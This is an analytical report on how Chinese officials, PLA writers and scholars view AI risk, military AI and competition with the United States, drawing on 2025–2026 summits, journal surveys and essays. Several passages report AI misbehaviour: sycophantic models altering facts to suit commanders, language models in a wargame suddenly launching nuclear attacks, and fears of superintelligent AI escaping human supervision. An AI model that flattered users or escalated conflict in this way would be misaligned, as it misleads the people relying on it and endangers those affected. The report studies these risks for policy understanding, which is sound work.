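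The Chinese list does not mention this agreement on terminology and uses "AI" throughout. The Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, and prefers it because "artificial" sounds fake to him. So an American document saying that China will discuss the risks of super intelligence does not show that China has agreed to discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI).

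AI is seventh on the Chinese list of eight outcomes, which does not include Xi's call for human control. According to Bessent, the idea of notifying each other of incidents came from the American side. Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would tell the other.

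Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement on military AI.

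Xi may have agreed in private to something he did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a specific commitment. The two governments can put such commitments in writing when they want to. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment. Without a Chinese text, Bessent's account is weak evidence of what Beijing accepted in Shenzhen.

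| Summit | Both governments | Chinese statements only | American statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | More official talks on AI | None of substance | "AI protocols" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, and a channel for incidents | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control | Agreement to say "super intelligence", and Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone |
| Shenzhen, November | No common wording on AI | A pledge of more cooperation on AI, and Xi's call to keep it under human control | Human involvement in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in major military operations |

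The Chinese readout from Shenzhen also did not mention chips, although the United States had tightened its export controls three days earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* calls chips one of the most closely watched subjects before the meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that stopping the spiral of new controls is very important for China, and the newspaper adds that the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. The omission therefore reflected diplomatic tact, and Beijing may be worried about dangers that its readouts do not mention.

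### Three motives for asking for human control

A diplomatic text shows what a government is willing to have quoted back to it. It is much weaker evidence of what the government believes, because a government gives up almost nothing by calling for human control of AI, and none is likely to argue for the opposite. Xi could have at least three motives for making this call. He may fear losing control of AI, want to slow a rival that is ahead, or want to win over third countries. What else we would expect China to say and do depends on the motive.

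If Xi is afraid of AI, his language should become more specific as AI becomes more capable, he should say similar things to his own officials, and he should give something up to reduce the danger. His language has become somewhat more specific. The 2023 initiative already mentioned human control, but by July 2026 Xi was talking about loss of control and emergency response. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also noticed that safety had moved up from its usual place near the end of leaders' remarks. China agreed to a channel for incidents as well, though it gives up little by doing so. There is no evidence of real sacrifice, since Xi did not offer to limit Chinese models and told his audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity".

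The Chinese statements fit badly with Trump's belief that China mainly wants to hold back the leading country. A government with that motive would propose a pause or a ceiling on capabilities, welcome any American call to slow down, and press harder when it was further behind. None of the statements proposes a ceiling, and in September Guo did not take up a slowdown that the heads of leading American companies were requesting. His refusal isn't decisive, because Amodei's appeal came with a warning about Chinese power, and endorsing it might have looked like accepting that China was the danger.

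Specialists disagree about whether Beijing's interest grows when it is behind. Lu attributes the greater attention to safety to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which makes the danger less distant and gives China a reason to show that it can lead responsibly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times in September that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. The two comments came two months apart, and Chinese officials may have changed their view of the gap in that time. But the timing of a statement can prove little when outsiders don't know how Beijing judges its own position. Each country's commentators also tend to portray the other country as anxious. According to Asia Times, for example, Chinese state media said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

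If Xi's main purpose is to win over third countries, he should talk mostly about access and fairness, and make his most concrete offers to developing countries. The Shanghai speech closely fits this description. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that such lines are not meant for officials in Washington, and that an offer of protection from exclusion will appeal to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to get those countries to use Chinese AI, though she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is working. But the aim of winning over third countries does not explain the incident channel well, since they gain nothing from it directly.

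Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) evidently consider AI safety both a useful subject for diplomacy and a serious danger. Their Chinese report for the Shanghai conference recommends technical work on safety tests and incident reports, partly because this is a less politically sensitive way into international cooperation. It also lists systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems first among the risks that governments should jointly declare intolerable.

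These observations suggest that most of what China says at large conferences is meant to court other governments. Fear plays a larger part in its talks with Washington, although Lee's account suggests that officials fear hacking at least as much as an AI that escapes control. The evidence is weakest for the third explanation, that China wants to slow a rival.

### Loss of control at home and abroad

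Xi gives loss of control over AI more prominence when he speaks to foreigners than when he speaks to Chinese officials and scientists. In a speech to Chinese scientists on 8 July 2026, he raised AI's risks only in the last of six points. Nine days later, speaking to a foreign audience in Shanghai, he included human control in the second of four points and returned to loss of control in his conclusion.

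The occasions explain some of this difference. One was an awards ceremony for scientists, where Xi wanted more discoveries, and the other was a meeting on governing AI. Xi had also raised loss of control at home first, so Beijing did not invent the concern for foreigners. Arcesati says he warned of it at a Politburo study session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. The regulator's safety framework, which Chinese developers are supposed to follow, also covers it.

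The difference is still a reason not to judge from diplomatic speeches how highly this fear ranks. A leader who thought loss of control was the greatest danger from AI would probably tell his own officials so at least as forcefully as he told foreign guests, because his officials are the ones who can act on it. Xi seems to regard loss of control as a real risk that particularly suits international discussion, partly because he can raise it without admitting a Chinese weakness or accusing anyone. The Shanghai speech may also influence policy at home. Arcesati notes that Xi was addressing the nation as well as the world, and Schaefer expects the speech to lead to stricter testing before Chinese companies release new models.

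## Military journals and the army newspaper

Chinese officers and defence engineers write about AI mostly for one another, so they have less reason than diplomats to worry about how foreigners will read them. They publish in technical and strategy journals and in the army newspaper, *Liberation Army Daily*. A single article carries little authority, so several researchers have read dozens or hundreds of them to see which worries recur.

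### Intelligentized warfare

Most of these authors write about "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), war in which AI is central to weapons, intelligence and command. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats intelligentization as the last of three overlapping stages of modernization. In mechanization, a military acquires modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. In informatization, it connects them and collects their data. In intelligentization, AI sorts the data, helps commanders decide and operates some of the weapons.

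Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese magazine article from October 2026, traces the first official use of the term "intelligentized warfare" to China's 2019 defence white paper and notes that no law or white paper defines it. The best-known definition comes from Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, and seems broad enough to cover almost any future war. Li describes an integrated war, built on networked devices, in which intelligent weapons and matching tactics are used on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

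The PLA's current guidelines still specify informatized warfare, the second stage. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, explain that the PLA and Party leadership decide what the prevailing "form of warfare" is and plan military strategy around it. People who write about intelligentized warfare are therefore mostly forecasting, which gives them some freedom to speculate. Xi wants the PLA to move to intelligentized warfare, but he has been careful about the pace. On 30 July 2026 he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

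### Three studies of the journals

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a Lancaster University study, covers the longest period. The researchers read every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that had both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in its title. There were 140 such articles from 1988 to 2022, with more than 800,000 Chinese characters in total. The researchers also used software to count words and find which ones appeared next to "USA".

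Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Interest also followed American events. The first article, in 1988, urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions, but few others appeared before 2015, when numbers began to rise quickly. The Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to preserve America's military lead with technology such as AI, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The researchers conclude that the Chinese authors see the United States as both a rival and a model.

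The researchers acknowledge that the selection rule favours enthusiasts, because people who write about military AI usually want more of it. It also misses articles about war or weapons whose titles don't include the word "military". The rule would have excluded Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's 2025 article on AGI, since its Chinese title contains neither of the two words.

CSET's 2020 study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, examined 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. The Chinese authors expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of enemy forces. They also expected it to weaken strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to rush into building more weapons. They tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes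 by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), also published by CSET, examines what Chinese experts think is holding the PLA back. Bresnick searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or paired AI with "weapon", then discarded irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

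Bresnick recorded the concerns and recommendations in each of the 59 articles. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he counted advice to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA is weak in it. This rule is sensible but can overcount weaknesses, since engineers in any country recommend more work in their own speciality.

Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Many of their complaints were mundane. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others noted that China had not fought a war for over four decades and that exercises are a poor substitute for combat when training an AI system. The experts also criticised Chinese sensors, communications, cybersecurity, technical standards and testing. Many distrusted AI itself, because they could not explain or predict its outputs and an enemy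 could deceive it. They were describing the systems of 2022 or earlier, so their remarks about what AI cannot do are probably much more out of date than those about paper records.

### What newer surveys add

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *Liberation Army Daily* published in 2023, so the sample did not depend on search terms. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI. The most common applications were decision-making, with 40 articles, and unmanned weapons, with 27.

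Many of the newspaper's contributors warned that unmanned weapons could escape their operators' control, start a war by accident or fight faster than political leaders can think. The contributors still favoured AI because they expected it to bring new forms of war in which many current problems would stop mattering. Takagi cites a comparison with the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced carriages.

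*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, is the most useful update. It reviews more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals, *Liberation Army Daily* and state television. Their main subject was the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to destroying it), followed by logistics. The Chinese writers worried about scarce data, officers who do not understand AI, hidden "backdoors" in software, and models that generate false information.

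However, Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI, escalation, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could not tell why. PLA researchers may not take these problems seriously, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may regard them as a job for civilians.

This seems to contradict Bresnick, who found that most of the authors cited thought emerging technologies could undermine strategic stability. Opinion may have changed after 2022, but differences between the samples could also fully explain the contrast. Six of Bresnick's seven keyword pairs contained "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", so the search favoured people who think about escalation. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an engineer writing about drone routes has no reason to mention a nuclear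 crisis. Neither study can establish how common the fear of escalation is within the PLA. Takagi's sample is better suited to that question, but it covers one year of one newspaper, and Takagi does not count the articles that discuss danger.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, tracked how often *Liberation Army Daily* affirmed that the commander makes the final decision. The number of articles doing so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Some of that increase may reflect more articles about AI.

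Lim also warns that Xi's purges of senior officers, which reached Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, in January 2026, could corrupt the data that military AI learns from. Officers who fear punishment have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. The military press often discusses incomplete or falsified data but almost never connects the problem with the purges. It has been more direct about faults in the software. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that in June 2026 the newspaper called AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases, a "severe threat". Frightened subordinates could give a commander the same false reassurance as a sycophantic model, but contributors can criticise the model more safely.

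### The gap as a diagnosis and an argument

Chinese authors often use the gap with the United States to argue for more funding. In 2017 Wang Li, of the defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that America had released the Third Offset strategy to widen its lead, and that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI research. Wang recommended more spending on the kind of work the company does. Bresnick found a similar case in the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who expected American restrictions to make it "impossible" for Chinese companies to obtain the best foreign technology. The vice chairman proposed a state industrial policy to fund companies like those in the alliance.

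The overestimates that CSET found in 2020 fit both explanations. An author may believe the most alarming figures out of fear of the United States, or choose them to win a larger budget. CSET notes that the experts often cited the gap to justify faster research and investment.

But not all of this literature is lobbying. Many of Bresnick's authors explained at length why AI may fail in combat, which someone who only wanted money for AI would have little reason to do. A larger budget also cannot fix some of the weaknesses they describe, such as the lack of combat experience. In a few of the 140 articles, authors argue against haste. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warn that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

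In a 2016 article, Hu Xiaofeng gave the best reason for spending early. Hu argued that an army can catch up in mechanization by buying new equipment, and in informatization by gradual effort, but that an army that falls behind in intelligentization may never catch up, "because war may not give you time". On this view, China could not safely wait to see whether the technology worked. The argument depends on AI producing a decisive advantage quickly, and Hu could not have known in 2016 whether it would.

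Other authors treat AI as China's chance to get ahead. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then at the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve", an image from motor racing. In August 2025 Fu Wanjuan of the National University of Defense Technology described the aim as creating a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Fu evidently meant a gap in China's favour, which is a more confident goal than catching up, the main theme of the articles before 2023.

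### Escalation and nuclear stability

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons starts from a concern about whether enough of China's nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, since deterrence depends on that ability. Mobile launchers and submarines survive mainly because they are hard to find. According to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief based on Chinese sources, analysts worry that American surveillance systems that use AI could locate China's launchers on land and at sea. The United States could then attack them with precise conventional or nuclear weapons, and AI could also improve its defences against any Chinese missiles that survived.

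This fear concerns American superiority and would exist even if every AI system worked perfectly. Chinese writers covered in CSET's 2020 study also feared that a new American anti-ship missile with AI guidance could help overwhelm Chinese air defences, and that American automated tools for finding software flaws could expose command systems. The concern about software flaws now looks far-sighted, since Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put automated hacking second among AI threats to China in 2026.

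Other fears concern AI on both sides, including China's own. Yuan describes how AI could leave leaders less time to decide, misjudge an attack because of poor data, or give hackers a way into warning systems. Neither country could predict what the other's opaque systems would do in a crisis. Conventional and nuclear forces may also share command networks, so an attack on one could look like an attack on the other. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises an op-ed in which Bresnick wrote that many Chinese defence experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. "Uncontrollable" here describes the war and does not imply that an AI system has goals of its own.

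These two groups of fears call for different remedies, but Chinese authors tend to recommend both. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a 2025 article, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao say that China must strengthen its ability to fight an intelligent war. They also want an international code of conduct and more cooperation with the United States. The authors Bresnick studied called AI a "double-edged sword" but still seemed to favour developing it, because they thought it offered the PLA its best chance of winning.

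More Chinese AI might protect the launchers, for example by helping to hide them or by giving earlier warning of an attack. But it would not slow a crisis down, and a second fast, opaque system could make the crisis worse. Authors who recommend both arming and negotiating seldom explain which should take priority.

Military writers are clearer about who is responsible. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that once "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States, deploys autonomous weapons widely, less will deter it from intervening in other regions. Wang and colleagues quote this passage as an example of PLA concern about an arms race, so at least one of the articles they read raised escalation.

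### "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"

Rong and Hu went well beyond this literature in *Liberation Army Daily* on 21 January 2025 by considering what would happen if AI matched or surpassed people. Both worked at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. The university trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission.

Hu was the better known of the two. A 2016 paper that Hu co-wrote on AlphaGo's military potential was the most cited of the 140 papers in the Lancaster study. According to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Xi personally signed an order commending Hu, and Hu's audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform by 2020. The article reflects the views of a distinguished enthusiast who had been predicting for nine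 years that AI would transform command.

Rong and Hu write "AGI" in English letters to make clear that they mean human-level intelligence, but they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI" and support some of their warnings with experiments on existing models. Parts of the article are therefore about the chatbots of 2024 rather than a future machine.

They first reject the idea that AI merely "enables" or "empowers" (赋能) existing weapons. Officials constantly use this term for AI in the economy. They argue that AGI would be different because it would speed up science itself. It would also make autonomous weapons fast and numerous enough to be strong in attack and hard to defend against.

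Rong and Hu's argument about first strikes depends on this advantage for the attacker. Some scholars hope that AGI will prevent wars by helping governments judge one another's strength accurately. Rong and Hu reply that accurate predictions may also make leaders overconfident, and that when attack is easier than defence, the best defence is to strike first. Each government would know that its rival could reason the same way, so waiting would become more dangerous for both. This logic is sound if AGI favours attackers, but Rong and Hu assert that without showing it, and AGI might equally help to intercept missiles or repair software flaws.

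The authors doubt that AGI could be an "ultimate deterrent" in the way that nuclear weapons are, because a government would lose much of the deterrent effect unless it let AGI fire weapons, which would give a machine control over human lives. They cite an experiment in which language models playing a wargame "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral position. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where the paper appeared. The researchers were at Stanford and other institutions. The translator confirms that the finding itself is accurate.

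Rong and Hu mostly ask questions about control. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and mention researchers who think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. One reason they give is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, though this is a reason to restrain people rather than AI. They do not suggest any method of control, or any point at which China should stop.

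The article ends with two priorities for the coming period, learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "surprise strike" with it. The Chinese word, 突袭, means a sudden military attack, not just an unexpected technical breakthrough. Rong and Hu don't describe such an attack, but earlier passages suggest that it might combine very fast autonomous weapons with faked battlefield information, and that the weaker army might have no chance to act. They don't name the adversary either, though most readers of the army newspaper would have known who was meant. Rong and Hu take loss of control seriously, but their final instruction to fellow officers is about an enemy, and they want the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI as well as to be cautious.

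### How typical the article is

Two days later the same column, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", printed a much more ordinary proposal from two members of an air defence brigade. Commanders would issue a list of targets, and software would assign each one to the most suitable weapon, as a dispatcher assigns orders. Wang and colleagues cite the piece as part of a steady run of articles on AI and the kill chain, one or two a month.

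The translator of Rong and Hu's article found no visible follow-up to it, and says that military writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards buying AI systems, connecting them to command networks and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The RAND survey supports this impression, though it stopped in July 2025. It covered the same newspaper in the months before and after the article and found little about uncontrolled AI.

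The military texts of 2026 are also practical. In August InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, described two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, a group of scholars proposed improving the decisions that people and machines make together. Zhu's proposal is hard to reconcile with *Liberation Army Daily*'s insistence that commanders make the final decision, or with the American account of what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. An October article in the newspaper opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces armies to change how they fight, often against their commanders' wishes. Its title urges readers to grasp the moment and momentum of military intelligentization.

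Rong and Hu's warnings about accidental first strikes and weapons that do not follow commands are nevertheless typical. Takagi found similar warnings throughout the newspaper's 2023 articles, and Bresnick found them in the journals. Rong and Hu's article is unusual in raising the possibility of a machine too intelligent for people to supervise. The writers Takagi studied generally thought that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it in the foreseeable future, and that people would always decide the outcome of wars.

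Two senior PLA teachers knew this argument by early 2025, but that does not mean the PLA was planning for AGI. The lack of follow-up could mean that other officers found the idea too remote once they had usable models, or that the discussion continued in internal journals, where a plan to counter an adversary's surprise strike would normally appear.

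## Scholars of international relations on competition with the United States

Chinese civilian scholars of international relations disagree with one another about the rivalry with the United States more openly than China's military officers do. Most think the United States wants to keep China behind in AI. They differ on what China could lose, and on whether Washington wants to contain a rival, help American companies sell their products or win a race it takes seriously.

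### A permanent place on the periphery

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong wrote *A Reshaped World?*, one of the bleakest accounts, soon after ChatGPT's release. The Washington think tank CSIS later published it in English. They think ChatGPT gives its makers a new kind of power over what people believe, because whoever sets a model's algorithms also influences the answers its users get. They also expect any lead in AI to grow, because a country that makes a breakthrough in algorithms or computing power can use it to speed up its other technologies, while latecomers have to follow the leader's line of research.

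AI also replaces cheap labour, which is much of what developing countries offer the world economy. Huang and Yao concluded that these countries may have to either learn from the leading countries and depend on them more, or take in industries that rich countries no longer want. Xi had described the AI revolution as a chance for China to "overtake on the curve", but Huang and Yao thought this would be hard for any country that could not trade freely in chips. According to Arcesati and Creemers, such pessimism became more common in China after the American chip controls began.

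Huang and Yao propose that China share its technology with developing countries to break up what they call America's "Technological Democratic Alliance". China would lead an international organisation for research on large models, and members would pool their social data in a common database. This proposal is hard to reconcile with their warning elsewhere in the essay that a foreign government could use AI to combine scattered data on a country's ports and resource shipments and so detect preparations for war. A government that believed this warning would be unlikely to give its data to a project led by China.

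Huang and Yao's forecast also looks too gloomy about China itself, because a lead in AI is evidently easier to narrow than they expected. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview from August, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that years of chip restrictions have failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier. Cai adds that Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had just alarmed Washington, still trailed the strongest closed American models.

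### Winning the countries in between

Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing also wants China to share its technology, but out of confidence. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares American laboratories to Daoists seeking immortality. The laboratories expect general models to reach a sudden moment of enlightenment and then surpass the best experts in every field. Di suspects that the models will keep getting closer to that point without reaching it. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman, because Chinese companies apply it to particular jobs in ports, mines and hospitals and earn money from customers.

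He expects the American AI boom to become a mania between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse, as the dot-com boom did. He sees few well-known AI companies other than Nvidia with real prospects of profit, and he thinks Nvidia and its customers are propping one another up with debts, orders and valuations. He advises investors to sell early and hold gold, silver and Chinese currency.

Di's strategy centers on the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. He thinks the country whose AI gets data and revenue from these people will improve its AI faster. He argues that cheap open models would win them over as Mao Zedong won the Chinese civil war, by "encircling the cities from the countryside". Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI adopted everywhere, in homes, hospitals and even armies, "even at a loss if necessary".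 The main danger he sees is that American companies might take these markets first. He also worries that American salaries will draw away China's best researchers.

The weakest part of the strategy is the link between open models and data. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own computers, and its developer then normally receives neither data nor payment. Chinese companies could still earn money from cloud services and devices built around their models, but only if foreign customers trusted them. Cai told Guancha.cn that overseas users care about data security and intellectual property as well as performance, and that releasing models is only a small part of building an international business. Cai also rejects the aim of pulling other countries onto China's side, and thinks China should instead offer them a way to depend less on any single supplier, whether American or Chinese.

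Di says little about whether China has its own AI bubble, an omission Rebecca Arcesati criticizes in her introduction to the translation. She adds, however, that China's economy is built to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits. Many Chinese financiers also worry about a bubble in China and, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, point out that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. In ChinaTalk's view, the high valuations more likely reflect state industrial policy.

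Even if only the American bubble burst, China would not necessarily gain an advantage. Di himself says that steady growth in a new technology begins after the hype ends. The dot-com crash ruined many investors, but American companies went on to dominate the internet.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), an article in a Peking University journal. They list the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison among the prominent Western figures who want governments to control AI much as they control nuclear technology. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia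 think the comparison rests on two mistakes, one about the technology and one about the Cold War.

Su and Jia argue that it is a mistake to infer that AI resembles nuclear weapons because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. Nuclear technology came from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited set of uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open research and gains its value by spreading into many kinds of work. In this respect, they think AI is closer to solar power. The risks also differ. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where it is. With AI, they argue, nobody can say in advance what the risks are or where they will appear, so developers know no more about them than regulators do.

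The other mistake is to treat the rivalry between China and the United States as a repeat of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no economic ties and led separate blocs, so they could agree between themselves to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. China and the United States depend on each other's supply chains, and many other governments and companies influence AI. Su and Jia fear that a nuclear-style regime would remind poorer countries of the limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed on latecomers. Those countries might then rush to develop AI before the rules restrict them.

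Su and Jia see the analogy itself as part of the threat because it spreads panic, encourages secrecy and can push governments into an arms race. They also warn that overwhelming attention to AI could draw money away from the next important technology. Their warning is general, but it applies to China's AI targets as well as America's.

Su and Jia say that regulators should focus on the important components that allow AI to spread, rather than try to control its final form. This weakens their case against controls, because advanced chips are such a component and Washington restricts them. Cai's interview contains a related objection, that the abilities of large models spread easily but chips and computing power remain scarce. If so, the most capable AI still depends on something that governments can count and withhold, as they do with uranium. Su and Jia also want societies to learn to live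 with uncertainty, but uncertainty does not favour light regulation, since someone who cannot rule out a catastrophe could just as reasonably ask for more caution.

Other Chinese scholars readily borrow from the Cold War. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, two contributors recommend something like the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dong Ting recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and first used it formally in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Dong wants a similar arrangement to give leaders a few hours to check whether a video is fake before they respond to it.

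Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a communication channel for accidents involving military AI. Officials would use it only to establish whether an anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading. They would exchange a few standard facts, such as the time, the sector affected and how confident they are about who is responsible. They would leave blame for later.

Su and Jia's objections hardly affect these proposals. A hotline is useful whenever two governments distrust each other and could misread an accident, whether or not AI resembles a bomb or governments can control how it spreads. The Chinese dispute is therefore mostly about non-proliferation, the part of the nuclear regime that would restrict who may have the technology. Chinese scholars have reason to dislike that part, since China is the main target of such restrictions in AI.

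### Export controls and the talk of a race

Cai gives the most detailed Chinese account of how American policy developed. In the first Trump administration, officials acted against particular companies and transactions, most famously by putting Huawei on the Entity List. Under Joe Biden, they tried to limit how capable Chinese AI could become and extended the controls from chips to manufacturing equipment, software tools and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. The Biden administration called this a "small yard, high fence", but Cai notes that the range of restricted technology kept growing. Trump's second administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards as a package. Cai told Guancha.cn that all three administrations regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI.

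Cai finds commercial motives within this consensus. Nvidia wants to keep selling its less advanced chips in China, because otherwise Chinese companies will replace them and Nvidia will lose revenue and influence. Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta, which favours open models, doubts that banning Chinese ones would help America. Politicians also use China in domestic arguments. During a dispute over a data centre in Utah, someone linked local opponents to China, but it was later conceded that there was no evidence for this.

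Su and Jia put more weight on deliberate politics, arguing that American hawks promote the Cold War comparison to mobilise support at home and justify a harder line on China. They describe the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI as an attempt to build a "technology blockade circle" around its rivals. They expect the blockade to fail because a blockaded country speeds up its own production. They cite DeepSeek as an example, though they admit its success does not prove China has broken through the blockade.

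Di thinks the Americans are sincere in what they say about the race. He says they fear that China will reach AGI first and hope that reaching it themselves will decide the whole contest. But he also calls the dream of superintelligence a comfort for a technology industry under pressure from Chinese competitors. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is more respectful in the Tsinghua collection, calling the American pursuit of AGI a rational choice that may bring quick breakthroughs but commits the country to one technical route and a few large companies. According to Lu, China treats general AI as infrastructure to build into the whole economy, which is more stable but makes breakthroughs harder to predict.

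Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Unless Lu is leaving out Politburo readouts, this implies that the 通用人工智能 in the April 2023 readout meant general-purpose AI.

| Author | Main danger to China | Purpose of American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yao | Lasting dependence on the countries that lead in AI | To preserve American hegemony |
| Di | Losing foreign markets and Chinese talent | To reach a decisive breakthrough first |
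| Su and Jia | Rival blocs and an arms race driven by fear | To isolate rivals and win support at home |
| Cai | Exclusion from advanced chips and foreign markets | To stay ahead, with companies pursuing their own interests |

Cai's view that the United States has mixed motives fits the events of 2026 best. The US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January but issued a new rule against rented computing power in November, so neither containment nor sales can have been its only concern.

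Chinese leaders who see mainly commerce in American policy can bargain for access, which would be pointless if they saw only containment.

Di and Cai also disagree about whether the controls have helped China. Di says that badly designed sanctions produced a complete alternative supply chain, and he expects a Chinese counterattack in chips within five years. Cai thinks pressure can have this effect but might not. In Cai's account, costs rise first, then companies find substitutes, and a real jump in ability comes only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or settle for inferior substitutes, the gap may become permanent. Cai's view is more convincing because it explains how the effort could fail, and it matches Xi's complaints about local governments duplicating industries.

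### Safety as common ground

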